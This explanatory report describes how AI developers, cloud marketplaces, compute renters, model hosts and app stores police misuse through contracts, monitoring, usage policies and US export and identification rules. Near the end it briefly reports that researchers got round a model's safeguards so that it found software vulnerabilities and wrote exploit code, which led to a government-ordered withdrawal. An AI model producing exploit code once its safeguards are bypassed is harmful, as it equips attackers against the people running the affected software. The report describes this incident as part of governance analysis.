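# How cloud and platform providers enforce limits on AI misuse

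## Who stands between an AI model and its user

Cloud and platform providers limit the misuse of artificial intelligence by controlling access to AI models, to the computers that run them, and to the sites and stores that distribute them. Misuse here means using AI to cause harm, whether through cyberattacks, fraud, weapons work, sexual deepfakes or covert surveillance. Most people reach a capable model only through a company's service, and that company can set terms, check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. How much a company can do depends on where it stands between the model and the user.

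A model's developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A provider is any company that stands between a model and its user by running the model, renting out computing for it or distributing it. One company can have several of these roles. Google, for example, trains models, resells other developers' models, rents out processors and runs an app store.

A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers using a very large dataset and, for leading models, tens of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with a smaller dataset, for example to improve its legal drafting. Inference is running the finished model to answer a prompt. Most everyday misuse happens at inference, and generating a single email takes seconds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a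 suitable machine can run inference without asking permission. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but people who want to use any other model have to go through a provider.

### Six routes to a model

Suppose a fraudster asks an AI model for a few hundred phishing emails, messages that pose as a bank or an employer to trick readers into giving up their passwords. Bank staff write similar emails about locked accounts every day, so anyone trying to detect the fraud needs to see the wording of the requests or know something about who is making them.

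The simplest route is the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, where one company holds the fraudster's account details, any payment details and the full conversation. The model may refuse. If it complies, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful or harmless) may still flag the exchange, and the company can close the account. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The group had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

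Developers also sell access through an API, which lets other companies build a model into their own products. If the fraudster uses a writing assistant built this way, the developer's customer is the assistant's maker, and the fraudster is one of perhaps thousands of people whose requests come through a single account. The developer still receives the text but may not know who wrote it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that app makers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a scrambled version of the username or email address that distinguishes users without naming them. The identifier is optional, but if an app maker supplies it, OpenAI can block one end user without blocking the rest of the organisation, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The app maker could also stop the fraudster, and it knows more about the person, at least if it follows OpenAI's advice to require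 a login and perhaps a credit card or ID.

Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform add another company to the chain. They resell access to models, often other developers' models, to customers who sign in and pay through an existing cloud account. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon itself runs automated checks on Bedrock traffic, does not share the prompts it retains with the model's developer, and may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or fails to answer its questions. Google Cloud also runs its own classifiers, and its employees may assess flagged prompts. But customers who want certain Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, must also agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring.

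Microsoft's marketplace contains both arrangements. For the models it sells directly, Microsoft analyses prompts and outputs for harmful content and patterns of abuse. For Claude, Azure (Microsoft's cloud) supplies the login, billing and governance controls, while Anthropic runs the inference and processes the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety staff even when the model runs on Azure. The same phishing request to a Claude model could thus be checked by Amazon, by both Google and Anthropic, or by Anthropic alone, depending on where the fraudster opened an account. If a fraudster spread the work across all three marketplaces, it's possible that no single company would see the whole pattern.

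Renting processors is more trouble but more private. The fraudster hires a machine by the hour, copies an open-weight model onto it and generates the emails there. The rental company knows the name and card on the account (either of which may be false), the kind of chips and the hours of use. It can also collect hardware measurements, known as telemetry, which can help to tell training from inference. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that clusters serving a model to customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored locally. But a machine writing phishing emails looks much like one writing legitimate emails. The company would probably learn of the fraud through a complaint, a report of a stolen card or the police. It could then close the account at once.

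Weights like those in that example usually come from a model-hosting site. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models. It offers request logs to organisations that publish models. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, these logs record the time of each download request, a scrambled user ID or internet address, the country and the software used, but not what the downloader did next. Publishers can also gate a model so that users must request access. For gated collections, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the default is automatic approval once the user agrees to share contact information. Meta is stricter with its Llama models and reviews each applicant's details, which can take a few days.

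A hosting site's main power is over the model itself. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, put it on Hugging Face under the name GPT-4chan, and used a chatbot based on it to post more than 30,000 messages on the board. According to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, and its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the features that let visitors run it in a browser. The staff later decided to block access completely, which ended new downloads from the site but did not remove copies that people had already made.

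An app store is similarly distant from the misuse. The fraudster installs a writing app on a phone, and the app sends prompts to its maker's servers or to a developer's API without passing them through the store. The store's operator can inspect the app before listing it and remove it later. The operator might well catch an app advertised as a phishing tool, but would have no reason to act against a general writing assistant.

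When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see or block the requests. The last company that could have intervened was the one that supplied the download. The remaining safeguards are outside AI. If the model is used to write phishing emails, for example, those safeguards are spam filters, the impersonated bank and the police.

### Private companies as regulatory intermediaries

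Governments have long used well-placed companies to help enforce rules. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) proposes putting a third party, the intermediary, at the centre of the study of regulation, which people usually picture as a relationship between a rule-maker and a target. The intermediary may monitor the target, advise the regulator or help put the rules into effect. Legal scholars had already asked when such a party should be held responsible for wrongs it did not commit. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered this question for people who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent client.

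A finance ministry cannot watch every transfer, but a bank already has a relationship with each customer and records each payment. International standards against money laundering therefore require financial institutions to keep records, verify identities and act against illicit flows. Airlines must similarly maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in specified cases. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses both examples to argue that companies which supply computing power could do similar work for AI. It adds that these companies would be easier to supervise because, at least at the scale leading models need, there are far fewer of them than banks. Laws in several jurisdictions already require cloud companies to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

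How well an intermediary performs depends partly on which side needs the other more. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* (2020) contrasts outside auditors with large companies that regulators order to police their own suppliers and business partners. An auditor's client can respond to a refusal by hiring another auditor, whereas a large company can stop doing business with the firms it polices, which may ruin them. One of the article's examples is Amazon, which the US Federal Trade Commission sued over purchases that children made inside apps. AI providers fall somewhere between the two. Their customers pay them, as an auditor's clients do, and can take a refused request to a competitor. But a provider whose model nobody else can match has power over its customers similar to the large company's. It has little such power over a fraudster who needs only passable emails, since many models can write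 them.

The comparison with banks also overstates what some AI providers can see. A bank sees the payment, which is what the law regulates, while a company renting out processors sees electricity use and network traffic. Criminals also evade bank controls. Heim and colleagues mention "structuring", which means splitting one large transaction into several small ones to stay under the reporting limit, and they expect customers with something to hide to disguise computing work in similar ways. Van Loo also worries that badly designed schemes of this sort would give private firms wide authority with little accountability.

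### The four capacities of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues assign compute providers four roles. As a *securer*, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft, using guards and locks at the data centre as well as firewalls and access controls. This helps prevent misuse because a thief who copies the weights of a closed model can run it where the developer can't see. They judge present defences adequate against opportunistic attackers, if customers do their share of the security work, but inadequate against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers.

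As a *record keeper*, a cloud provider stores information about who its customers are and how much hardware they use. Providers already collect most of this information for billing. Investigators can use the records to trace an incident back to a person or company, and governments can use them to see where large AI projects are under way.

A *verifier* goes further and checks what customers claim. It can confirm a customer's identity, classify the work on its machines as training or inference, and estimate how much computing the work used. Heim and colleagues consider all of this feasible or likely feasible for very large customers. Checking which model a customer is running, or on what data, is harder because the provider would have to inspect code and data that its systems are normally designed to keep private.

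Finally, the provider acts as an *enforcer* by restricting access. It can close an account, stop a job, reduce the available computing power, or hold a job until the customer produces the right approval. Closing accounts is easy and common, but providers cannot currently block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a provider may act on a police tip without having found anything itself, or report what it finds to a regulator without cutting anyone off.

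The proposal covers compute rental, where customers run their own software, and concentrates on work costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. It expressly excludes services that offer ready-made models, though the paper notes that the four capacities could also help there if governments wanted to regulate such services. The fraudster in the phishing case would fall outside the proposal on ChatGPT or Bedrock because those are ready-made services, and on a rented machine because the bill would be too small.

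*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) extends the argument to inference. Many of the companies that supply computing for training also serve inference requests, so in principle they could keep records and check identities there too. The volume of requests makes this difficult in practice. A large training run lasts a long time and has one identifiable customer, whereas inference consists of many small requests, many of them generated by software. Checking each request also intrudes more on privacy than checking a training run. Of the twenty monitoring, verification and enforcement methods that Ansari reviews, fifteen use technology that major providers already use commercially, but they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capabilities. Most email fraudsters probably fall within that range. Ansari treats models run on consumer hardware as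 a gap in coverage.

A company that runs the model itself can be a much stronger verifier than the compute provider Heim and colleagues had in mind, because the prompts and outputs pass through its systems. For each of the six routes, the table shows whether the provider handles prompts and outputs and what it can shut off.

| Route | Identity | Billing | Telemetry | Content | What it can switch off |
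|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | Account holder; app users often unnamed | Yes | Yes | Prompts and outputs | A request, a user or an account |
| Cloud marketplace | Cloud account holder | Yes | Yes | Prompts and outputs; reviewer varies | One model or the whole service |
| Compute rental | Account holder | Chip type and hours | Power, network and chip use | Normally none | A job, a machine or an account |
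| Model-hosting site | Login or internet address | Little or none | None after download | The model, not its use | The model's page and new downloads |
| App store | App maker and store account | Purchases through the store | Little | The app, not the prompts | The app's listing |
| Private computer | None | None | None | None | Nothing |

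## What providers forbid in their terms

Anyone who uses a model service enters a contract with its provider, and the contract lists forbidden uses. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), a person agrees to these restrictions by using Claude. Business customers accept the longer *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporates the usage policy, a policy on supported countries and the terms for particular services.

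A clause against phishing gives the provider grounds to act without going to court, though it doesn't prevent phishing. Anthropic may suspend a business as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the business or any of its users has broken the usage policy, and it accepts no liability for the resulting losses. It can also ask customers to verify who they are and what they are using the service for. Ending the contract for a breach takes longer because the customer has 30 days to fix it. If a customer's forbidden use of Claude leads someone to sue Anthropic, the customer must pay for the defence and any judgment, and the usual cap on damages (one year's fees) doesn't apply. This liability might worry a software firm more than a suspension would, but a fraudster with a stolen card has little reason to fear either.

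### Bans, conditions and remedies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), both revised in autumn 2026, prohibit many of the same things, including fraud, malicious hacking, weapons development, sexual material involving children, intimate images made without consent, and attempts to bypass the companies' safeguards. Both rule out phishing emails. They differ more on politics, policing and sexual content.

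| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans design and production, targeting software and the arming of drones | Bans development, procurement and use, including of conventional weapons |
| Police and courts | Bans decisions on whom to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence | Requires its own approval for law enforcement uses; bans predicting crime from profiling alone |
| Politics | Bans deception, fake personas and voter suppression | Bans campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference |
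| Sexual content | Bans all explicit content, including erotic chats | Bans sexual violence and non-consensual or underage content |
| Hacking | Bans it without the system owner's authorisation | Bans "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
| Training other models | Bans training on Claude's outputs without authorisation | Bans training substitutes for OpenAI's own models |

Both companies also permit some risky uses with conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, in which a qualified person must review the model's recommendation and have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. A landlord could therefore use Claude to rank rental applications, but not to reject applicants automatically. Anthropic waives the advance review for a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying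 an insurance claim. OpenAI similarly requires human review before a system automates high-stakes actions, and its list of areas also includes critical infrastructure and migration. Firms that offer tailored legal or medical advice through its models must involve a licensed professional.

Model providers have a hard time checking whether customers meet these conditions. For example, Anthropic can see a prompt that asks Claude to rank prospective tenants, but not whether anyone reads the ranking before the rejection letters go out.

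Customers with a good reason to do something the rules or safeguards normally prevent can apply for an exception. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for customers accepted into its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to its policy that covers only that partner, the approved use and the agreed conditions.

The big cloud companies have their own rules, generally worded more broadly. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and permitted automated decisions in areas such as housing and employment if a human supervised them. AWS's Responsible AI Policy, as it read in 2025, barred customers from using AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control, a much narrower ban than Anthropic's,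 which also covers designing the weapon. Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services, as of 2024, focused more on how customers build their applications. It required them to provide meaningful human oversight, test the product and limit users' inputs and the outputs they could get.

When users break its rules, Anthropic reserves the right to warn them or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI says violators may lose access or face unspecified "other penalties", and it lets them appeal. Microsoft describes a gentler process in its documentation for the Azure OpenAI Service. It emails the customer and typically gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

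### How the rules change

OpenAI's published changelog shows that the company stopped reviewing most applications built on its models before launch and began looking for violations afterwards. In 2021, it barred customers from building tweet and Instagram generators. In October 2022, it let developers launch without waiting for approval, and that November it stopped requiring them to register, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring.

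Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. It published the latest version on 8 October 2026, and the rules took effect on 12 November. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, prompted partly by misuse the company had seen during the year. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across several sections. A new section on deceptive campaigns combines them and also bans a newer tactic, planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. For example, a group of websites might pose as unconnected and confirm each other's claims.

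The weapons section of Anthropic's usage policy now covers the software and components that make a weapon work. Anthropic had found several attempts to build weapons guidance or control software with Claude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the changes, *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026). The surveillance section bans tracking people without their consent, whether live or by analysing old data. New rules also cover physical equipment that acts on Claude's outputs without human approval. If a machine could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it, and limits on things like speed or force must be built into the machine or a separate controller, where a faulty output can't change them.

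The revision loosened other rules. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

Anthropic drew headlines by banning "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models. It intends the ban only for extreme cases, not for ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Kimmins (2026), in *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot*, noted that it was unclear how the company would tell the difference, and that the main means of enforcement remained Claude's existing ability to end a conversation. The rule has little to do with protecting people from misuse, but it shows how freely a company can add to its list of prohibited uses.

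### How terms pass down the chain

Suppose the fraudster uses a writing assistant whose maker buys Claude through Google Cloud. The maker has a contract with Google for the cloud account and must also accept Anthropic's rules for the model. In its terms for Google Cloud customers, Anthropic (2024) barred them from building competing products with Claude and restricted them and their users to countries it supports. The fraudster may have agreed only to the writing assistant's own terms.

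Anthropic says its current policy covers everyone in this chain, including customers of cloud marketplaces and the end users of products built on Claude. In practice, its contractual hold on the fraudster is indirect, through the assistant's maker. Under the commercial terms that apply to direct customers, a business is responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic can suspend the whole account over one user's conduct. This gives the business good reason to copy the bans into its own terms and remove users who break them. Anthropic also requires the business to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot and to follow extra guidelines if it serves minors. But the commercial terms don't specify how a business must look for abuse, so some may look less carefully than others.

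The software firm takes on more responsibility when the developer sees less. By default, OpenAI may log its API customers' prompts and outputs to check for abuse. Approved customers can have that content left out of the logs, and in return they become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies. This arrangement is sensible if the customer is a hospital with a compliance department, but riskier if the customer wanted privacy and has nobody to do the checking. OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers, with written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

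Model routers and AI gateways mainly sell access to many developers' models through a single connection, which puts another company between the developer and the user. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required such intermediaries to get its approval in advance. They must also match its safeguards, investigate violations and coordinate enforcement with it, according to a Chinese financial news brief, 东方财富网's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026). Ordinary apps that use an OpenAI model for some features don't need approval. OpenAI dropped prior review for app makers in 2022 and has now brought it back for the firms most likely to hide the end user from it. Anthropic bans unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

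### Exclusions by country and ownership

Some terms exclude customers because of their location or ownership, regardless of how they plan to use the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their products out of China. In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its restrictions after finding that Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced a ban on any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. The ban also applied to customers of third-party clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

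Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, even if the companies are based abroad and their staff mean well. It also feared that such companies would train competing models on Claude's outputs. Because the first concern is what a company might have to do later, good conduct now does not exempt it. A Chinese-owned maker of accounting software in Singapore therefore loses access, as does a military contractor. The rule also benefits Anthropic commercially by keeping potential rivals away from its models, though Anthropic gives up their fees.

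The November 2026 rules apply the same approach to Russia. They block organisations controlled by people from Russia, including those that reach Claude through cloud platforms, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026). Enforcement looks uneven so far. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude. These are self-reports and don't show how often either happens.

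A government can also impose an exclusion. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* that the company called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

### The dispute with the US Defense Department

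Governments can negotiate terms that other customers can't. Anthropic's policy lets the company tailor its restrictions by contract to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national security work case by case. It requires human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and prohibits mass domestic surveillance.

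Anthropic's negotiations with the Defense Department broke down in February 2026. The company refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated it a supply-chain risk to national security, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The designation rests on a procurement statute that Congress wrote to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Being designated threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the department.

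The two restrictions were much narrower than Anthropic's public policy, which bans targeting software and battlefield management altogether. The company was evidently willing to let the military do much that it forbids everyone else.

The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials denied any plan to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to remove humans from decisions to kill, but argued that the law and the chain of command should settle such matters and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. He also argued that surveillance law did not yet account for AI's ability to assemble scattered, individually harmless records into a picture of anyone's life. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about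 who would decide if the military's plans changed, and less about what it should do in 2026.

Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute. Both rulings were provisional. Anthropic has not softened its published terms since then. The policy in force since November still bans weapons targeting and the tracking of people without consent, and it allows negotiated exceptions.

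### Whether private companies should set the limits

A broader version of the department's complaint applies outside the military. The people who write usage policies are unelected, yet they can change the rules for a very large number of users at about a month's notice. These changes can directly affect public life, as with the rules on vote targeting. A legislature would have to debate restrictions on political advertising openly, and people could challenge them in court, whereas a user suspended by OpenAI can appeal to the company.

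Defenders of these restrictions usually argue that a company may choose its customers and what it sells them, just as a printer can turn down a pamphlet. They also point out that a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers do and can change its terms faster than legislators can pass laws. Anthropic's ban on seeding AI systems with fake sources, for example, took effect five weeks after the company announced it.

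The strength of the reply depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. It works well against the Defense Department, which has a huge budget and other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. But OpenAI's current policy also rules out mass domestic surveillance, so changing supplier would not necessarily have freed the department from that restriction. Buyers have the same freedom to choose, so the department was entitled to stop buying Claude, but the designation went further by pressuring other companies to stop too.

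The reply is weaker when the customer is a small business that has built its product on one model, or a journalist whose work resembles a listed high-risk use. Such customers can't negotiate, and if the leading developers adopt similar rules, going elsewhere may mean using a worse model. That is a reason to want clear rules, notice and a real appeal, but only a weak reason to make companies serve everyone, since a provider that could not turn customers away would have to keep serving a fraudster until a court told it to stop.

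## What the law requires of providers

Providers write their own usage policies and decide how strictly to enforce them. No general US law requires a company to detect that a customer is producing phishing emails. Recent AI laws mostly apply to developers, which must assess the models they train and report serious problems. The laws that apply to cloud companies and other providers mostly predate today's models or serve another purpose, such as keeping advanced chips from China.

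| Law | Duties on developers | Duties on providers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer-identification proposal | None | Identify foreign customers of compute rental | No final rule |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report large training runs | Report very large computing clusters | Ended January 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | None as developers | Get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force |
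| US child abuse reporting law | Only if they run a service | Report material they know about | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents | None | Starts January 2027 |
| EU Digital Services Act | None as developers | Act on notices of illegal content | In force |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks | Indirect, through security | In force |
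| China's generative AI measures | Only if they run a public service | Stop illegal use and report it | In force |

### The proposed identification rule for compute rental

Foreign hackers often rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can get a court order. To make this harder, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on 19 January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (rented computing) to verify the identity of foreign customers. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to foreign resellers of American cloud services and called for reports on AI training (Arnold & Porter, 2024).

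Commerce combined the two orders in a single proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which its export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published on 29 January 2024. Under the proposal, each provider would keep a written programme for identifying its customers, much as a bank does. According to the law firm Blank Rome, Commerce would also be able to restrict access for particular foreign customers or whole jurisdictions, and providers would have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Violations could bring significant civil and criminal penalties, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*.

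The proposal covered services on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", including free trials, according to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024). This definition includes rented servers but not ChatGPT, where the software is fixed. A foreign fraudster would therefore have had to show identification to rent a server for generating phishing emails, but not to use a chatbot for the same purpose. An American would not have faced the full check in either case, although a provider has to ask all its customers for some information to tell which are foreign.

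The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, supported the aim but not the method. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. A capable hacker can evade the checks by using a stolen identity or renting from a company outside American jurisdiction. But the checks could still stop careless criminals and leave a trail for investigators.

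The Commerce Department seems never to have issued a final rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

### Executive Order 14110 and what remains of it

Executive Order 14110 also created reporting duties that did not depend on the proposed rule. Developers had to tell the government about training runs above a set amount of computing, and companies had to report very large computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the threshold for clusters was a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second combined with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at eight-bit precision. Officials would learn from a cluster report where the computing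 power was, but not who was renting it or why.

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which ended these duties and removed the basis for the proposed reports on foreign training runs. His own 2021 order provides separate authority for identity checks, so Commerce could still finish that part of the rule. Ansari considers Executive Order 14110 a useful precedent because it showed that governments can administer reporting by cloud companies, but accepts that nobody tested the reports against companies trying to hide something. The precedent is even weaker for identity checks, which never got past the proposal stage.

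Customer checks have since returned in a narrower form, as conditions on chip exports. Under a January 2026 rule on licences to sell certain AI chips to China and Macau (Federal Register, 2026), the buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the exporter must send BIS a description of those procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, including China, Belarus and Cuba. A cloud company that doesn't need one of these licences has no such duty.

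### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could not avoid the restrictions by taking delivery outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance confirming that the licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

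BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy a thousand chips for its Singapore office could therefore rent them from a nearby data centre.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It leaves part of the old advice in place and regulates the chips in the data centre instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More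 than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites.

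The chip seller must find out whom the data centre will serve. The data centre must investigate its customers and "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in the listed countries, according to the rule as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Under US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company can't avoid liability by refusing to ask.

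The duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local banks and later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese developer, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's statements about the legality of these older arrangements are contestable.

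*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

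The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is not meant to prevent everyday misuse. A licence is needed when a Chinese hospital group rents 2,000 H100s to train a diagnostic model, but not when a fraud ring of any nationality uses ten chips. A company may also be able to evade the rule easily by hiding its ownership or dividing its work among unrelated data centres, whose operators would each see only part of it.

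### The forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Five months earlier, a government order had applied export controls to AI models themselves, leading Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The Commerce Department issued the order on 12 June, and it applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that this included the company's own foreign employees. The order also covered cyber defenders from allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

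Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. But David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts "murky".

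Anthropic then trained a classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. DW cited a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and address them. If the classifier resolved the government's concern, demanding that fix would have disrupted users much less than an 18-day shutdown. It therefore matters whether Anthropic had already refused such a demand, as Sacks claimed, but the public record doesn't establish whether it had.

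The legal basis is also uncertain. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block chip sales, but nobody had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. Controls on exporting a model's weights would not have affected ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers. To reach those users, Commerce had to treat either remote use or the model's outputs as an export. A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the export rules fit the situation poorly, since BIS has said that potential access to information does not count as a release of it. The House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

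Whatever its legal merits, the order worked because Anthropic ran the models and could both switch off its own service and remove the models from the cloud marketplaces. No government could have recalled an open-weight model this way.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers.

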